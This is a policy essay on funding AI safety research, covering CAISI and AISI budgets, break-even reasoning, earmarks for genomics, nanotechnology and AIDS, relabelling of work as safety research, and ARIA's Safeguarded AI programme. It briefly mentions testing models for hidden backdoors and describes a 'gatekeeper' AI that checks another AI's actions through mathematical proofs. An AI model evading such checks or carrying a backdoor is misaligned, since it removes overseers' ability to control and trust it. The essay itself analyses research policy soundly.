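The listed tasks would cost $52 million, enough for about 150 specialists. A "limited" version of the centre would cost $26 million a year and could run basic evaluations, but it would have little time for companies or foreign partners. The Institute for Progress puts CAISI's current funding at $15 million, made up of a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, about what the limited version would cost, but it prepared that request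 before the spring's most capable models came out.

A costing is easier to challenge than a percentage because a critic can dispute a single line. For example, the Institute for Progress expects the tests to run for many years before they need major updates, so that the people who build them can move on to other work. But METR's tasks could no longer measure the strongest models reliably by May 2026, which suggests that CAISI would have to keep building new tests and that $24.6 million could be too low. Comparing staff numbers with AISI's is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows what another government chose to pay for, and that government may have chosen badly.

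The same think tank calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI evaluation if it gave it the same share of government spending as Britain does. That figure seems too high. AISI's £66 million was about 0.005 per cent of Britain's roughly £1.3 trillion in public spending in 2025/26, and the same share of about $7 trillion in US federal spending would be about $350 million.

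More importantly for a research earmark, the $84 million would buy very little research outside government. The Institute for Progress set contracts and grants at 10 per cent of the cost of staff and overheads, or about $7 million. It acknowledges that testing for hidden backdoors (secret ways to make a model misbehave) and for resistance to attack is still an open research problem, and that CAISI could employ far more people on it before returns diminished. It kept its estimate low partly because others can do much of that work. Discovering a method can't be costed like running an established evaluation, because nobody can say how many researcher-years it will take.

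The Institute for Progress would prefer a larger appropriation to cover CAISI's $69 million shortfall, but it points out that CAISI's parent agency has some discretion over about 70 per cent of a $1.1 billion research account. If the agency took the $69 million from that flexible part, the other research it funds from that part would lose about 9 per cent of its money.

Hiring may be harder to fix than funding, because a budget for 150 specialists can be spent as planned only if 150 specialists want the jobs. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026), the centre had no permanent leader in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research. The government had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Staff had recently begun to report informally to a White House office.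 Some people thought this might bring the centre more money, while critics worried that officials would alter or mute its findings.

Australia is debating a similar sum for a much smaller country. In May 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, proposed giving the national institute up to A$100 million a year, against the A$29.9 million that the government had announced for it. Because the proposal says "up to", it would guarantee no minimum, as with CAISI's appropriation. The full A$100 million would be roughly 40 per cent more per head than Britain would spend on AISI in an average year to 2030, if all of the October top-up arrives by then. Spending more per head isn't necessarily wasteful, because testing a model for dangerous skills costs much the same in Canberra as in Washington. But a model behaves the same way in both places, so Australia could share many of the tests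 with its allies and spend its own money on gaps in their work.

Some proposals reserve money for a method instead of a problem. The New Lines Institute (2026) recommends spending $1.5 billion over five years on "neuro-symbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with explicit logical rules, because it thinks the most versatile forms of machine learning aren't reliable enough for the most sensitive uses. That would be $300 million a year, or 9 per cent of the federal total that CSIS gives. If the approach disappointed, the ring-fence would keep the money from the alternatives. It is safer to reserve money for a problem while nobody knows which methods will mature.

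### How much harm $10 billion would have to prevent

In March 2026 RAND, an American policy research institute, examined a national investment of $10 billion in trustworthy AI. Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026), a page on a public discussion site, describes the method as a break-even analysis across plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. An analyst using this method calculates the least harm the research would have to prevent to be worth its price, rather than predicting how much it will prevent. She then judges whether that minimum seems achievable.

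In its simplest form, for a single possible disaster, the calculation is:

required cut in the chance of disaster = (cost × benefit forgone per dollar) / (chance of disaster × loss if it happens)

Each dollar spent on the programme forgoes $1 of benefit if the government would otherwise have left the money with taxpayers, and more if the programme displaces useful research. DSIT's estimate for British research, £8 of benefit for each £1 spent, is a demanding benchmark. The probabilities and losses below are invented, not taken from RAND, to show how the result changes with them.

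| Chance of disaster | Loss | Expected loss | Cut needed at $1 forgone | Cut needed at $8 forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 trillion | $10bn | 100% | Impossible |
| 10% | $1 trillion | $100bn | 10% | 80% |
| 10% | $10 trillion | $1,000bn | 1% | 8% |

In the middle case, a 10 per cent cut in risk means lowering the chance of disaster from 10 per cent to 9. Many people would find it believable that $10 billion of research could do this. Hardly anyone would believe it could cut the risk by 80 per cent, so the answer depends heavily on displacement.

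The losses could come from several ordinary accidents instead of one catastrophe. Parametrix, an insurance analytics firm, estimated that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. AI did not cause that failure, but preventing two AI failures of the same size would roughly repay $10 billion. People who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe can therefore still use the test by entering ordinary accidents.

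Break-even analysis is weak for immature methods because it shows only how well the research must work to justify the money, when the dispute is about how well it will work. A sceptic who accepts W1 and W2 can agree that a 10 per cent cut would justify the money and still expect no cut. The analysis can also justify almost any programme if the assumed loss is large enough, because even a tiny reduction in the chance of that loss then appears to be worth billions.

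The method can also justify a programme that is far too big. Suppose the expected loss is $100 billion, the first $1 billion of research cuts the chance of disaster by 8 per cent, and the next $9 billion cuts it by another 4 per cent of its original level. The whole programme prevents $12 billion of expected harm for $10 billion, so it passes. But the last $9 billion prevents only $4 billion of that harm, so a government that checked only the total would overspend. Returns could easily fall this quickly in a young field, where good researchers are scarce. Ten billion dollars is about three years of the entire federal budget for non-defence AI research, so how fast the government spent it would matter as much as the amount.

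A passing result also doesn't mean that a government should start now, because waiting, regulation or compulsory insurance might pass by a wider margin. A proper comparison would require the same calculation for each of them.

### The genome project's 5 per cent

The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA, is the best-known case of reserving a fixed share of funding to study a technology's consequences. James Watson, who ran the NIH's part of the project, announced in 1988 that some of the money would go to ethics. The share began at about 3 per cent in 1990 and rose to 5, and in 1993 Congress required the NIH's genome centre to spend "not less than 5 percent" on ethical and legal issues. The centre's director could waive the minimum in any year when too few proposals met the usual standards of peer review, if he certified this to Congress.

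The NIH programme began before ethicists had agreed on their methods, and it spent roughly $300 million over its first 25 years. Its grants supported studies of how to offer people tests for the cystic fibrosis gene and of how insurers and employers might misuse genetic information. In 1997, a task force that grew out of the programme recommended closer oversight of genetic tests. The work on discrimination contributed to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, a federal law that Congress took 13 years to pass. The funding also created a community of lawyers, philosophers and social scientists who understood genetics, many of whom would probably have worked on other subjects without it.

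Critics called the programme a full-employment act for bioethicists. A House committee made a more substantial complaint in 1992, arguing that the programme had no reliable way to turn its research into policy. Other critics doubted that scholars would question the genome project while it was funding them. Lori Andrews, a lawyer who chaired the programme's working group and resigned in 1996, later wrote that Watson had said he wanted a group that would talk and get nothing done. Watson liked to provoke people, so he may not have been wholly serious, but funding a group from a share of somebody else's budget does make it dependent on the people it is supposed to examine.

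A percentage was fairly easy to enforce in this case because the larger budget was one centre's appropriation, which Congress set every year, and an official could nearly always tell a study of insurance law from an experiment in DNA sequencing. Neither condition holds for AI. Public AI research runs through many agencies and subjects, and the same engineer can use the same computers to make a model safer or more capable. A one-third floor for AI safety would also take a much larger share of the budget from other AI researchers than the 5 per cent floor took from geneticists.

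### The 10 per cent that nanotechnology did not get

Nanotechnology uses materials so small that they can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. By 2008 the US government was spending about $1.5 billion a year on it through the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates many agencies. Toxicologists worried about the particles' effects on the lungs, and that year a study in mice found that long carbon nanotubes could cause damage resembling the early effects of asbestos. Like AI safety researchers, the toxicologists had immature methods. They lacked standard samples and disagreed about whether to measure a dose by weight, surface area or number of particles.

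Andrew Maynard, a physicist who advised the Woodrow Wilson Center's project on nanotechnology, told a House committee in April 2008 that at least 10 per cent of the federal nanotechnology budget should go to research on environmental, health and safety risks. Environmental groups also wanted much more money for this research, as did some companies, which feared that one scare could turn the public against their products, as had happened with genetically modified food in Europe. Officials and advisers responsible for the federal nanotechnology programme resisted a fixed share. They thought that scientific need and the number of capable researchers should determine how much went to risk research, and that general research on how nanomaterials behave would help toxicologists too.

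That June the House passed a bill that required a plan for safety research but set no minimum share, and the Senate never passed it. Agencies reported spending about $68 million on safety in 2008, or just over 4 per cent, when 10 per cent would have been about $155 million. Spending still grew without a quota, from $38 million in 2006 to about $75 million by 2009, and the share passed 5 per cent early in the next decade. The failed campaign for 10 per cent may have contributed to that rise, because agencies that wanted to avoid a mandate had a reason to increase spending themselves.

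Estimates differ on how much of the reported money paid for research on risks. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked the 119 projects that agencies had counted as safety research in 2006. It found that 22 of them, with about a fifth of the money, were not mainly about the risks of nanotechnology. Many were about using nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards. Maynard's project applied a stricter standard and found only $13 million of highly relevant work. So the share for 2006 was about 3 per cent according to the agencies, 2 per cent after the audit and 1 per cent according to the advocates. No law required a particular share that year, and a binding 10 per cent would have given agencies a much stronger reason to count generously.

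No nanotechnology health disaster has followed, but this doesn't show whether reserving 10 per cent would have been worthwhile. People's exposure to the most worrying materials has stayed fairly low, and the safety research that did take place may have helped prevent a disaster.

### Relabelling

Relabelling means renaming ordinary work as safety research to meet a quota. A funder can do it without lying because so much work is borderline. Suppose a research council spends £1,600 million on AI, of which £160 million is plainly safety research and another £240 million pays for software verification, security and fairness. A one-third quota requires £533 million of safety research, which appears to add £373 million. If the council counts the borderline work, it needs only £133 million of new projects. Other fields then lose less money, but only because the quota funds less new safety research.

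In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues showed how the same thing can happen with test results. They combined a range of language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one measure of general capability, then compared it with the models' scores on tests that researchers used to measure safety. More capable models did better on many of the safety tests, including a well-known one for truthfulness. A company could therefore make a bigger model in the usual way and report the higher score as progress on safety. Scores on some other safety tests, including some for bias, had little connection with capability.

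An improvement can still be useful when the correlation is high, since a model that invents fewer facts is safer for its users whatever the cause. But a high correlation suggests that the improvement would have come anyway and that reserved money adds little. The models in the study are now old, and the correlations may have changed, but a funder can cheaply repeat the check with current models before deciding which benchmarks a grant-holder may use as evidence of success.

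Regulators would struggle to check a fixed percentage using companies' own accounts. Gan notes that Anthropic treats its computing power as a single pool, which it assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Its 6 per cent estimate for safety covered a single week, so a regulator who ordered it to raise that share to a third would have no regular record for checking compliance. Cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but they can't easily see whether the training is meant to make the model safer. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 avoids this problem because it requires controls and outside auditors but reserves no computing power for safety.

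Research that advances both safety and capability can be a legitimate use of money reserved for safety. In Gan's model, customers lose less from required safety research if it also speeds up capability, because better models reach them sooner. A regulator who knew this could therefore require more of it. It is worth finding out whether safety research has this effect before fixing a share. When it does, choosing without knowing adds 7 to 11 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe as Gan varies the other assumptions, compared with at most about 1.1 points when safety research has no effect on capability.

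An auditor can catch the cruder forms of relabelling by reading descriptions of individual projects, as the Government Accountability Office did for nanotechnology. It helps if the funder defines safety research before announcing the quota and records how much it already funds. But auditing £533 million of grants is a much bigger job than auditing 119 projects, and experts would disagree about more of the grants. A fixed sum with a published list of funded projects is easier to check because nobody has to classify the rest of the AI budget.

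In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that the share of company effort devoted to safety and beneficial uses change with the evidence. The government would name in advance the level of automated AI research at which severe risks become likely. If companies passed it, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues aren't sure that slowing development in this way would do more good than harm, and they want preparations that cost little if the danger never comes. Their plan avoids paying for a large share years before anybody needs it. But officials could apply the threshold only if evaluations were good enough to detect when a company had passed it, and somebody would still have to decide which work makes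 automation safer. A company can reassign its chips within days, but it can't find several hundred experienced safety researchers that quickly unless somebody has already paid to train them.

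## How to protect a budget without fixing the research agenda

A government that reserves money for AI safety research can commit to how much it will spend and to which methods it will fund. If it promises £20 million a year for AI safety research in general, its funders can drop interpretability next year and put the money into evaluation, but they can't do so if the money was promised to interpretability, even when the results are disappointing.

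An immature field has good reasons to want a secure budget and the freedom to change its methods. A doctorate takes three or four years, and a team that builds a new test needs other teams to try it and find its faults, so researchers are unlikely to enter the field if its funding could end within a year. The field needs freedom to change its methods because nobody knows yet which ones will work. The American search for human cancer viruses, which had a planned route to a vaccine, shows the danger of fixing both the budget and the methods.

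The usual objection to a broad purpose is that it protects money badly. Ministers can take money from the budget, because hardly anyone outside the field will notice if "AI safety" gets £15 million instead of £20 million. They can also count other work towards the total, as people do when they describe all £415 million of Britain's October 2026 package as money for AI security. A narrow purpose makes both easier to spot. If a law reserves £20 million for testing whether models deceive their users, an auditor can read the grants and check whether they fund such tests. A funder who wants to leave the choice of methods open therefore needs other ways to stop ministers from cutting the budget or counting other work towards it.

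### Six devices and their costs

A broad purpose works better when it names the harm to prevent and lists the work it excludes. UKRI's *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, a 2026 call for proposals, set no research priorities beyond novel, fundamental work on AI, but it ruled out areas that the leading companies already emphasise. An AI safety fund could likewise exclude problems such as AI models making up facts, which companies already work on. But officials have to judge borderline cases, and applicants who are good at describing their work will have an advantage.

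Staged release means paying for a short first phase and continuing only with the projects that pass a review. Suppose a fund wants to support 30 projects that would each cost £650,000 over three years, a total of £19.5 million. It could give each project £150,000 for the first year, then give the better half the remaining £500,000 each. That would cost £12 million and leave £7.5 million for new ideas. If each team spent two months of its first year applying for the rest, the fund would lose about £750,000 of research, a modest loss. The more serious risk is that reviewers of an immature field can't tell which half is better and so abandon as many good projects as bad ones.

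A fund that can carry unspent money forward doesn't have to rush to spend it before the financial year ends. An official who has £3 million left in February and can't keep it will be tempted to fund proposals she turned down in October. But researchers in other fields who have just lost a grant will ask why £3 million is unspent, and a minister who needs savings will find unspent money easier to take than money that already pays somebody's salary.

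An expiry date forces a decision that nobody would otherwise have to make. It also shortens the fund's useful life. Staff start to look for other jobs in the last year, and a five-year fund can't take on a four-year doctoral student after its first year without finding money for the end of the degree. The date also may not hold, since Congress often keeps funding programmes after they lapse.

Funding a range of competing approaches protects against a wrong guess about which will work. If 12 approaches each had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72 per cent. But approaches that share an assumption tend to fail together, so 12 grants may amount to only two or three independent attempts. Awards can also be too small for some research. UKRI's *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) offered £12.05 million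 for speculative research on making AI systems explainable, with a limit of £602,500 per award. That pays for 20 projects at the maximum, but none could afford to train a large model.

The last device is to let a programme director stop a project without waiting for a committee. It is the fastest of the six and depends most on one person's judgement. It can take several years to tell whether a director stopped work for good reasons or out of impatience. Fixed terms help a little, because a new director has less reason to defend a predecessor's choices.

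Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, recommends that funders match the way they fund work to the maturity of the technology. Fundamental questions would get small, fast grants from researchers serving fixed terms as grant managers. Work with clear technical milestones, such as securing the computers that train large models, would get dedicated organisations and advance promises to buy the result. He also wants the US government to publish a yearly survey of progress and revise its priorities accordingly. In support of fast grants, he cites an earlier NSF scheme in which more than 10 per cent of projects were linked to transformative results, but this figure is hard to interpret without the equivalent for ordinary grants.

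### Ten per cent for AIDS

In the early 1990s the NIH and Congress agreed to spend about a tenth of the agency's budget on AIDS research. No drug could yet control the virus for long. Most patients died within a year of diagnosis, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Less funding for AIDS*, and activists had demonstrated at the NIH to demand faster work on treatments.

The agreement fixed the share at 10 per cent but left the methods open. The *FY 2015 Trans-NIH Plan for HIV-Related Research* explains that the law required the NIH's Office of AIDS Research to plan all the agency's work on the disease and set priorities within it. Officials could therefore shift money between drugs, vaccines and basic immunology as they learned more, without asking Congress to rewrite the rule. In 1996 doctors began to use combinations of drugs that turned HIV into a condition people could live with for decades.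 This progress was not due solely to the reserved funding, because drug companies did much of the work and the research had begun before the agreement. But the agreement shows that a government can reserve a large sum for a problem without choosing the solution in advance.

The share survived for nearly twenty years after those drugs arrived. It had no expiry date and no condition for ending it, so someone had to propose taking money from AIDS researchers. The amount also rose with the NIH's budget, regardless of what AIDS researchers needed. When that budget nearly doubled between 1998 and 2003, 10 per cent of it went from about $1.4 billion to $2.7 billion.

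Opposition grew once money was short. At a U.S. Senate hearing in the 114th Congress (2015–2016), a senator said the NIH had lost about 22 per cent of its purchasing power over a decade. Critics complained that diseases such as heart disease did far more harm in the United States than AIDS but got a smaller share of the money, according to *What does a disease deserve?* (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, 2015). Supporters could answer that AIDS was still killing about a million people a year worldwide. The dispute was partly about whose suffering an American agency should count, which no review of the science could settle.

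The NIH took about two years to end the rule. COSSA's *HIV/AIDS Research Portfolio Review Working Groups Submits Science Priorities Report* (2014) reports that the NIH's director, Francis Collins, asked a working group to identify the most important AIDS research under a tight budget, and that in May 2014 the group sent him priorities for the next three to five years. Congress then left out its usual instruction to keep the 10 per cent. In December 2015 Collins told his advisers that the case for a special share was "not a defensible one", since no other disease had one, according to a news report republished by KNUST, a university in Ghana.

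By then the share was worth $3 billion a year. The NIH planned to redirect $65 million of AIDS grants in the first year to focus more on ending the epidemic, according to KFF's *NIH Announces Plans To Drop 10% Budget Set-Aside For HIV/AIDS Research*. That is about 2 per cent of the total, but officials were reviewing only the grants that had come up for renewal. If a fifth of the money was up for renewal that year, which is a guess, the $65 million was about a tenth of what they reviewed. Some of that research had little direct connection with HIV, so the broad purpose had allowed some dilution, though much less than one might expect from the objection.

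When the NIH gave up the fixed share, it also tightened its control over research content. Its new list of high priorities, reproduced in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *NIH Priorities for AIDS Research*, included vaccines, prevention, and less toxic, longer-acting treatments. Pesquisa FAPESP describes this as a shift away from basic science. Collins's *Statement on NIH Efforts to Focus Research to End the AIDS Pandemic* still listed basic research among the areas that AIDS money would support, so the shift was probably partial. After more than twenty years of research, officials knew enough to be more selective about methods.

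After the reserved share ended, the NIH kept spending $3 billion or slightly more a year on AIDS. Its total budget grew by more than half over the next eight years, so the share going to AIDS fell gradually to about 7 per cent. A gradual decline is much easier on laboratories than a sudden cut, and the NIH could manage it because other research was growing.

### Too fast, then too little: the Global Challenges Research Fund

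Britain's Global Challenges Research Fund is a less successful example of funding for a broad purpose. In 2015, the government announced £1.5 billion over five years for research on the problems of developing countries. The money came from the aid budget, so every project had to aim mainly at the welfare or economic development of those countries. Within that rule, researchers could study almost anything, from crop diseases to refugee law.

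The Independent Commission for Aid Impact, which examines British aid spending for Parliament, reviewed the fund in 2017. It found that the government had expanded the fund quickly, before it had a clear strategy for choosing among so many subjects. The commission worried that many individually respectable projects might achieve little together. It wanted a stronger focus on the most important development problems, a way to measure the fund's overall results, and a clearer approach to working with institutions in poorer countries.

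Aid accounting made the rush worse, because spending counted towards Britain's aid target only in the year the money went out. This gave funders good reason to favour British universities that could start at once over a new partnership in Malawi that might need a year to set up. UKRI later sorted its part of the fund into six themes and appointed a leader for each, which dealt with some of the commission's complaints, though appointing the leaders before most of the early money had gone out would have cost less.

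Then the government cut the aid budget, which paid for the fund. British law set an aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income, but it only obliges ministers to explain themselves to Parliament when they miss it. In 2021, citing the cost of the pandemic, ministers lowered aid to 0.5 per cent. That March, UKRI told universities that it had £125 million for aid-funded research in the coming year, £120 million less than it had already committed. It asked them to cut or delay existing projects, including partnerships with researchers abroad who had relied on the grants to hire staff.

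The fund was vulnerable because it depended on the larger aid budget, which ministers wanted to reduce and cut as a whole. Its broad purpose contributed little, since a fund restricted to malaria vaccines would have been just as exposed. The episode also weakens the case for treating signed grants as safe, because UKRI's terms allowed it to change or end them. A signed grant gave researchers notice and a stronger argument for keeping their funding, but did not guarantee it.

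For AI safety, the worry about speed is probably more relevant than the worry about scale. The Global Challenges Research Fund is more than twelve times as large as the October top-up for AISI. But if DSIT had to spend the top-up in one financial year, AISI would face the same temptation to fund whoever could start first.

### Safeguarded AI and the £18 million that moved

The clearest test of a flexible agenda in AI safety is the Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024. ARIA, the agency that funds high-risk research, has put £59 million into it. The programme's founding plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), argued that evaluations and red-teaming could reveal problems but never show that none remained. It called instead for mathematical guarantees, which hardly anyone was working on because most researchers thought them impossible or impractical.

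His plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check what another AI system was about to do. If a power company wanted an AI controller to balance supply and demand on the electricity grid, experts helped by a powerful model would first describe the grid mathematically and define an unacceptable outcome, such as a blackout. A second system would look for a proof that the controller's chance of causing a blackout was no higher than some tiny limit, and a small, trusted program would check the proof. Developers would train the controller to make such proofs easier to find.

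Dalrymple divided the work between building the mathematical tools, training AI systems to use them, and trying the results in industry. He also had a political aim. He estimated that people thought the world was about 30 years from being able to rely on AI with guarantees of this kind, and that such systems would provide about 3 per cent of the economic value of unrestricted AI. He hoped a successful programme would change those impressions to 13 years and 6 per cent. On his model of the incentives, competing countries might then find it rational to agree to use advanced AI only behind gatekeepers.

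ARIA planned to divide its funding for the programme's underlying theory among many awards, but to fund only one organisation to train the AI systems. For the theory, it planned 10 to 16 awards, with up to £3.5 million in the first year, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* (2024). Dalrymple expected those researchers to change problems every few months if they needed to. For the training, ARIA (2025) offered one grant of £18 million, about 30 per cent of the programme's budget, with a deadline of 1 October 2025. It chose a single organisation partly for security. The same techniques could help people misuse AI, so Dalrymple wanted the work in one place with strict controls on leaks, which a dozen university groups could hardly have provided.

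ARIA never awarded the grant. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five leading models were all more capable than he had expected, and that METR's measurements showed the same trend. He now thought companies would soon develop many of the skills he had planned to pay for. Shortly before the deadline, he told colleagues he would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they could simply stop, and the chief executive agreed.

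The decision probably saved most of £18 million from going to work that companies were about to do anyway. ARIA could stop because it had paid only for a first phase, in which up to five teams spent three and a half months developing proposals. Those teams had partly wasted their time, as had anyone else who was preparing a bid. A conventional research council would have found it much harder to stop so late, because applicants would have been entitled to expect a fair competition under the published rules. There is also a good argument for such rules. A handful of people made ARIA's decision in a few conversations, and the public has Dalrymple's account of their reasons but no independent check on them.

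ARIA then cancelled another planned competition, for applications such as energy grids and clinical trials, and shifted that part of the programme towards cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that the original plan assumed companies might not make dangerous dual-use AI openly available, and that events had disproved this. Existing application projects could run to their scheduled end, and the contracts for mathematical tools did not change. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

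Ammann moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools in *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 revision of the plan. She also thought a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. AI agents now write software far faster than people can check it, so Ammann wants them to produce a proof along with the code. A small trusted program could then confirm that the code meets its specification, though people would still have to check that the specification itself is right.

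This goal is more modest than Dalrymple's and has a better record. Ammann cites a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter that carries a crew. The main obstacle was that proofs for large systems took too much human effort, and AI might take over that work. The £59 million programme, an early bet on an immature method, has therefore moved some way towards software verification, an established field. That may be a sensible response to evidence, but it also moves money from making AI systems themselves safe to using AI to make other software safe. The tools could still apply to systems that contain neural networks, so the programme has not left AI safety altogether, but a strict auditor of an AI safety earmark might refuse to count the full £59 million.

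The programme's flexibility also has limits. ARIA changed the tasks, the applications and the director, but every version of the plan has relied on formal proof. If nobody can write useful specifications for powerful AI systems, the dozen or so theory projects will all be set back. A broader fund could have moved the £18 million to interpretability or evaluation.

It is too early to say whether ARIA's approach has worked. The most concrete result on its programme page comes from a team studying drug supply chains, which interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the chains. This is useful preparation for a guarantee, but nobody has yet shown that an AI system in real use meets one. The revised programme is due to end in late 2027. By early December 2026, ARIA was taking cybersecurity proposals on a rolling basis and reviewing them every quarter. Teams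 that win funding will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each system they build. ARIA may decide to fund nobody in a given round, which is a simple protection against the pressure to spend.

### The two university laboratories

UKRI is trying staged release on a larger scale, though for AI in general rather than for safety. In June 2026 it chose laboratories led by University College London and the University of Oxford to look for new ways of building AI systems. They will share up to £60 million over six years. UKRI gave each about £8 million at first and made the rest, almost three quarters of the total, depend on an assessment in autumn 2026. It had not announced the outcome by early December, but the decision was not due until the start of February 2027 under its original call.

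That timetable sensibly gives a laboratory that fails time to wind down. The first research grant lasts 18 months from May 2026, while the larger one would begin in May 2027. A laboratory that got bad news in February 2027 would still have money until the end of October to finish experiments and help staff find other jobs. UKRI also funds at least ten doctoral students in each laboratory through a separate six-year grant, so EPSRC, the research council running the competition, can stop the research without cutting off the students' funding (EPSRC, 2026).

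However, the review comes at about six months, when a new laboratory may barely have finished hiring, so the reviewers can judge its plans and management but hardly its science. Assessing a safety method properly would take much longer, because other teams need time to repeat the results. UKRI will probably learn more from the further reviews it plans after about three and five years.

A new laboratory may also be unlikely to fail an early review. More than 350 people came to the launch of the Oxford laboratory, and the University of Oxford soon began recruiting partners and fellows for it. These people will have an interest in its survival, as the advocates of waiting would predict. UKRI would also look foolish if it closed a national laboratory within a year of the minister's announcement.

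UKRI originally planned one laboratory with £40 million, but there are now two, and each can expect up to £30 million. Funding a second approach leaves a smaller budget for each, which seems a good trade when nobody knows how the next generation of AI will work. According to the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*, the laboratories will also get computing power worth tens of millions of pounds. The original call let the government reschedule computing time for national emergencies or other priorities, so the laboratories have a fairly firm amount of computing but less control over when they can use it.

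### A department that can move money during the year

DSIT has given itself similar freedom over its whole research budget. In its plans to 2029/30, it describes moving money between years when a project is unavoidably delayed, and between programmes when a call attracts too few applicants. It can also cut back research that isn't delivering and "double down" on discoveries that might bring growth or other benefits.

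DSIT's freedom to move money can help or harm a young field. If a method began to work, DSIT could expand it within months instead of waiting for the next spending review. But new fields often attract few good applicants in their first year. If the department treated low take-up as a reason to move the money, it would penalise AI safety research for being new, and researchers who had spent that year preparing an application would find less money when they were ready. HM Treasury's cap also limits how much DSIT can move between years.

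DSIT's successors may not follow its plans, either. *Charging towards the battery electric future*, a November 2026 notice from Innovate UK, refers to a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, so responsibility for at least some research may already have moved. Whichever department holds the budget, a reserve for AI safety would need an explicit exception from these powers, or it would last only until another programme needed the money more.

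### A worked design

Suppose Britain set up a fund of up to £150 million over five years for AI safety research outside government, separate from AISI's own testing. It would begin at £20 million a year, enough for about 44 awards of the Alignment Project's average size. It would then grow slowly, so that young researchers would not face the sudden shortage of openings that followed the doubling of the NIH's budget. The table gives the annual budget in millions of pounds under each of the three decisions ministers could take halfway through.

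| Year | Grow | Hold | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 35 | 30 | 15 |
| 5 | 40 | 30 | 5 |
| Total | 150 | 135 | 95 |

The founding document would define the purpose as preventing serious harm from AI systems, without naming any methods. It would exclude research that uses AI against other threats, such as disease, and research on remedies that companies already have good commercial reasons to develop.

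Half of each year's budget (£10 million in the first year) would go to competing approaches, and no single approach could take more than a third of that half. Projects would get one year of funding at first and up to two more after a review. A fifth of the budget (£4 million) would pay independent teams to repeat important results, including results from outside the fund. Another fifth (£4 million) would go to doctorates and shared tests, and the director could spend the last tenth (£2 million) on promising ideas that came up between funding calls.

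The doctorates would be the best protected. UKRI's laboratories have up to £1.9 million for ten students, or about £190,000 each, and at that rate 40 students would cost £7.6 million. If all 40 began in the first year, they could finish their four-year degrees before the fund ended, even if ministers decided to close it.

The director would serve a single five-year term and could stop any project with three months' notice, after publishing the reason. The director would have no control over the replication budget, because someone who has backed an approach shouldn't be able to cancel the work that tests its results. HM Treasury would let the fund carry forward up to a fifth of its annual budget, and any unspent money above that would return to general research. DSIT could not move the fund's money elsewhere during the year.

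A short review after 12 months would check only hiring and spending. The main review would begin after 27 months, and ministers would publish their decision by month 30, six months before the fourth year's budget took effect. Most reviewers would come from neighbouring fields such as statistics, security and psychology, and none could hold a grant from the fund. Until the decision, the fund could commit no more than £20 million for the last two years, the amount the table sets aside for closing the fund.

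Applicants would have said at the start which of the tests of a mature method their own method failed, and the reviewers would look for improvement on those tests. They would use conditions that the government had published before the first call:

- **Grow** if at least half of the projects have improved their method on a test they named, outside teams have finished at least 15 replications, and the fund is turning away proposals that its reviewers rated as good.
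- **Close** if fewer than a fifth of the projects have improved their method, or if the fund has twice failed to find enough good proposals to spend its annual budget.
- **Hold** in every other case.

A project would also count as a success if it showed that a method doesn't work and an outside team confirmed the result. Otherwise researchers would have a reason to hide failures, which are especially important to know about when a field's methods are immature. The numbers in these conditions are judgements, and someone else might reasonably choose a third instead of a half. A public evaluation would take place in month 54, and the fund would end after five years unless ministers created another.

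This design leaves several objections unanswered. It doesn't identify a source for the money. Its average of £30 million a year is about 0.2 per cent of DSIT's planned research spending, and other researchers will lose that amount if HM Treasury adds nothing. The design also couldn't stop a future government from cutting the budget, as ministers cut development research in 2021. Protecting the budget by statute might make a cut more embarrassing, but Parliament could repeal the protection.

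The reviewers would also have to use judgement where the methods are weakest. Researchers choose the tests they promise to improve on, and some will choose easy ones. Outside teams may be unable to repeat results on the most capable models if the companies that own them refuse access, and grant conditions cannot force those companies to provide it.

Thirty months may be too long to wait for a decision. ARIA changed its plans less than a year and a half after Safeguarded AI began, because AI had advanced faster than its director expected. The director of this fund could stop projects just as quickly, but its total budget would stay on the published path until the main review, even if the danger arose before then.
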